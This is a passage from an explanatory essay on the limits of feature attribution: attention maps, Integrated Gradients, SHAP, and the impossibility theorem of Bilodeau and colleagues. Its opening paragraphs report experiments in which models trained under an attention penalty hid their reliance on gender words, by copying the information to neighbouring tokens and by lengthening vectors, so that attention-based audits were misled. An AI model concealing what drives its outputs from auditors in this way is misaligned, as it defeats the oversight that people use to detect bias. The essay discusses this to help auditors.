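The models learned several ways around the penalty. Recurrent connections can copy information from a gender word to its neighbours, which the model can attend to without penalty. When the researchers prevented this copying, models tended to give the penalised words longer vectors, so that a small attention weight still had a large effect. In a transformer, Attention Rollout might trace some of the copying between tokens, but it would not account for the longer vectors.

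The usual reply is that ordinary training has no such penalty, so these models don't show that normal attention is misleading. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that anyone who relies on attention has to know how the developer trained the model. An outside auditor often doesn't know this, but can still swap "Ms." for "Mr." in a biography and see whether the answer changes. Realistic edits remain useful against all these manipulations, because the manipulated model has to keep giving its original answers on realistic inputs for the manipulation to go undetected.

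### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even without tampering, some maps cannot guarantee an answer to the engineer's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means the scores add up to the output minus its baseline value, which here may be an average over many baselines. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different subsets of the others.

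The theorem fixes an input $x$, a feature $j$, a baseline and a range extending $\delta$ on each side of $x_j$. It also fixes two ways the output might behave as the feature varies within that range, such as rising and falling. It assumes that the baseline gives some probability to values just outside the range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

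Under these assumptions, every test that uses only the method's scores at $x$ to decide between the two behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is a test's lowest probability of a correct answer across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer across all models with the second. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no such test can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

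Two models with one feature each show why, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output falls from 0 at $x = 0$ to −0.1 at $x = 0.9$, then rises through 0 at $x = 1$. The second model's output is the negative of the first's. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 0 in both models. The gradient at the input distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the first model, whose output is rising, and −1 for the second, whose output is falling.

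The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all models in a class, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests varied single pixels, so they don't show how well a map finds something as large as a hospital tag.

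The proof does not apply to the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because neither is complete. If a single model has a gradient at $x$, that gradient describes the output correctly within a small enough range. The paper's formal version of this claim is too strong, because it uses one range for a whole class of models. For any range, a class of ReLU networks includes one with a kink inside that range, and that network's gradient at $x$ does not determine its output beyond the kink. SmoothGrad has a similar limit, because models with the same average slope over the noise can behave differently close to the input.

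The theorem doesn't cover Attention Rollout either, because Rollout's scores sum to one whatever the output is. But its map doesn't depend on the class weights, so it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers a class score. A gradient map that displays absolute values can't show this either.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They estimate that for ten pixels that vary by up to 5%, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, provided the output cannot change too quickly. The engineer needs far fewer runs, because they already suspect the tag and know which edit to make to each X-ray. A map can save work by suggesting that edit.
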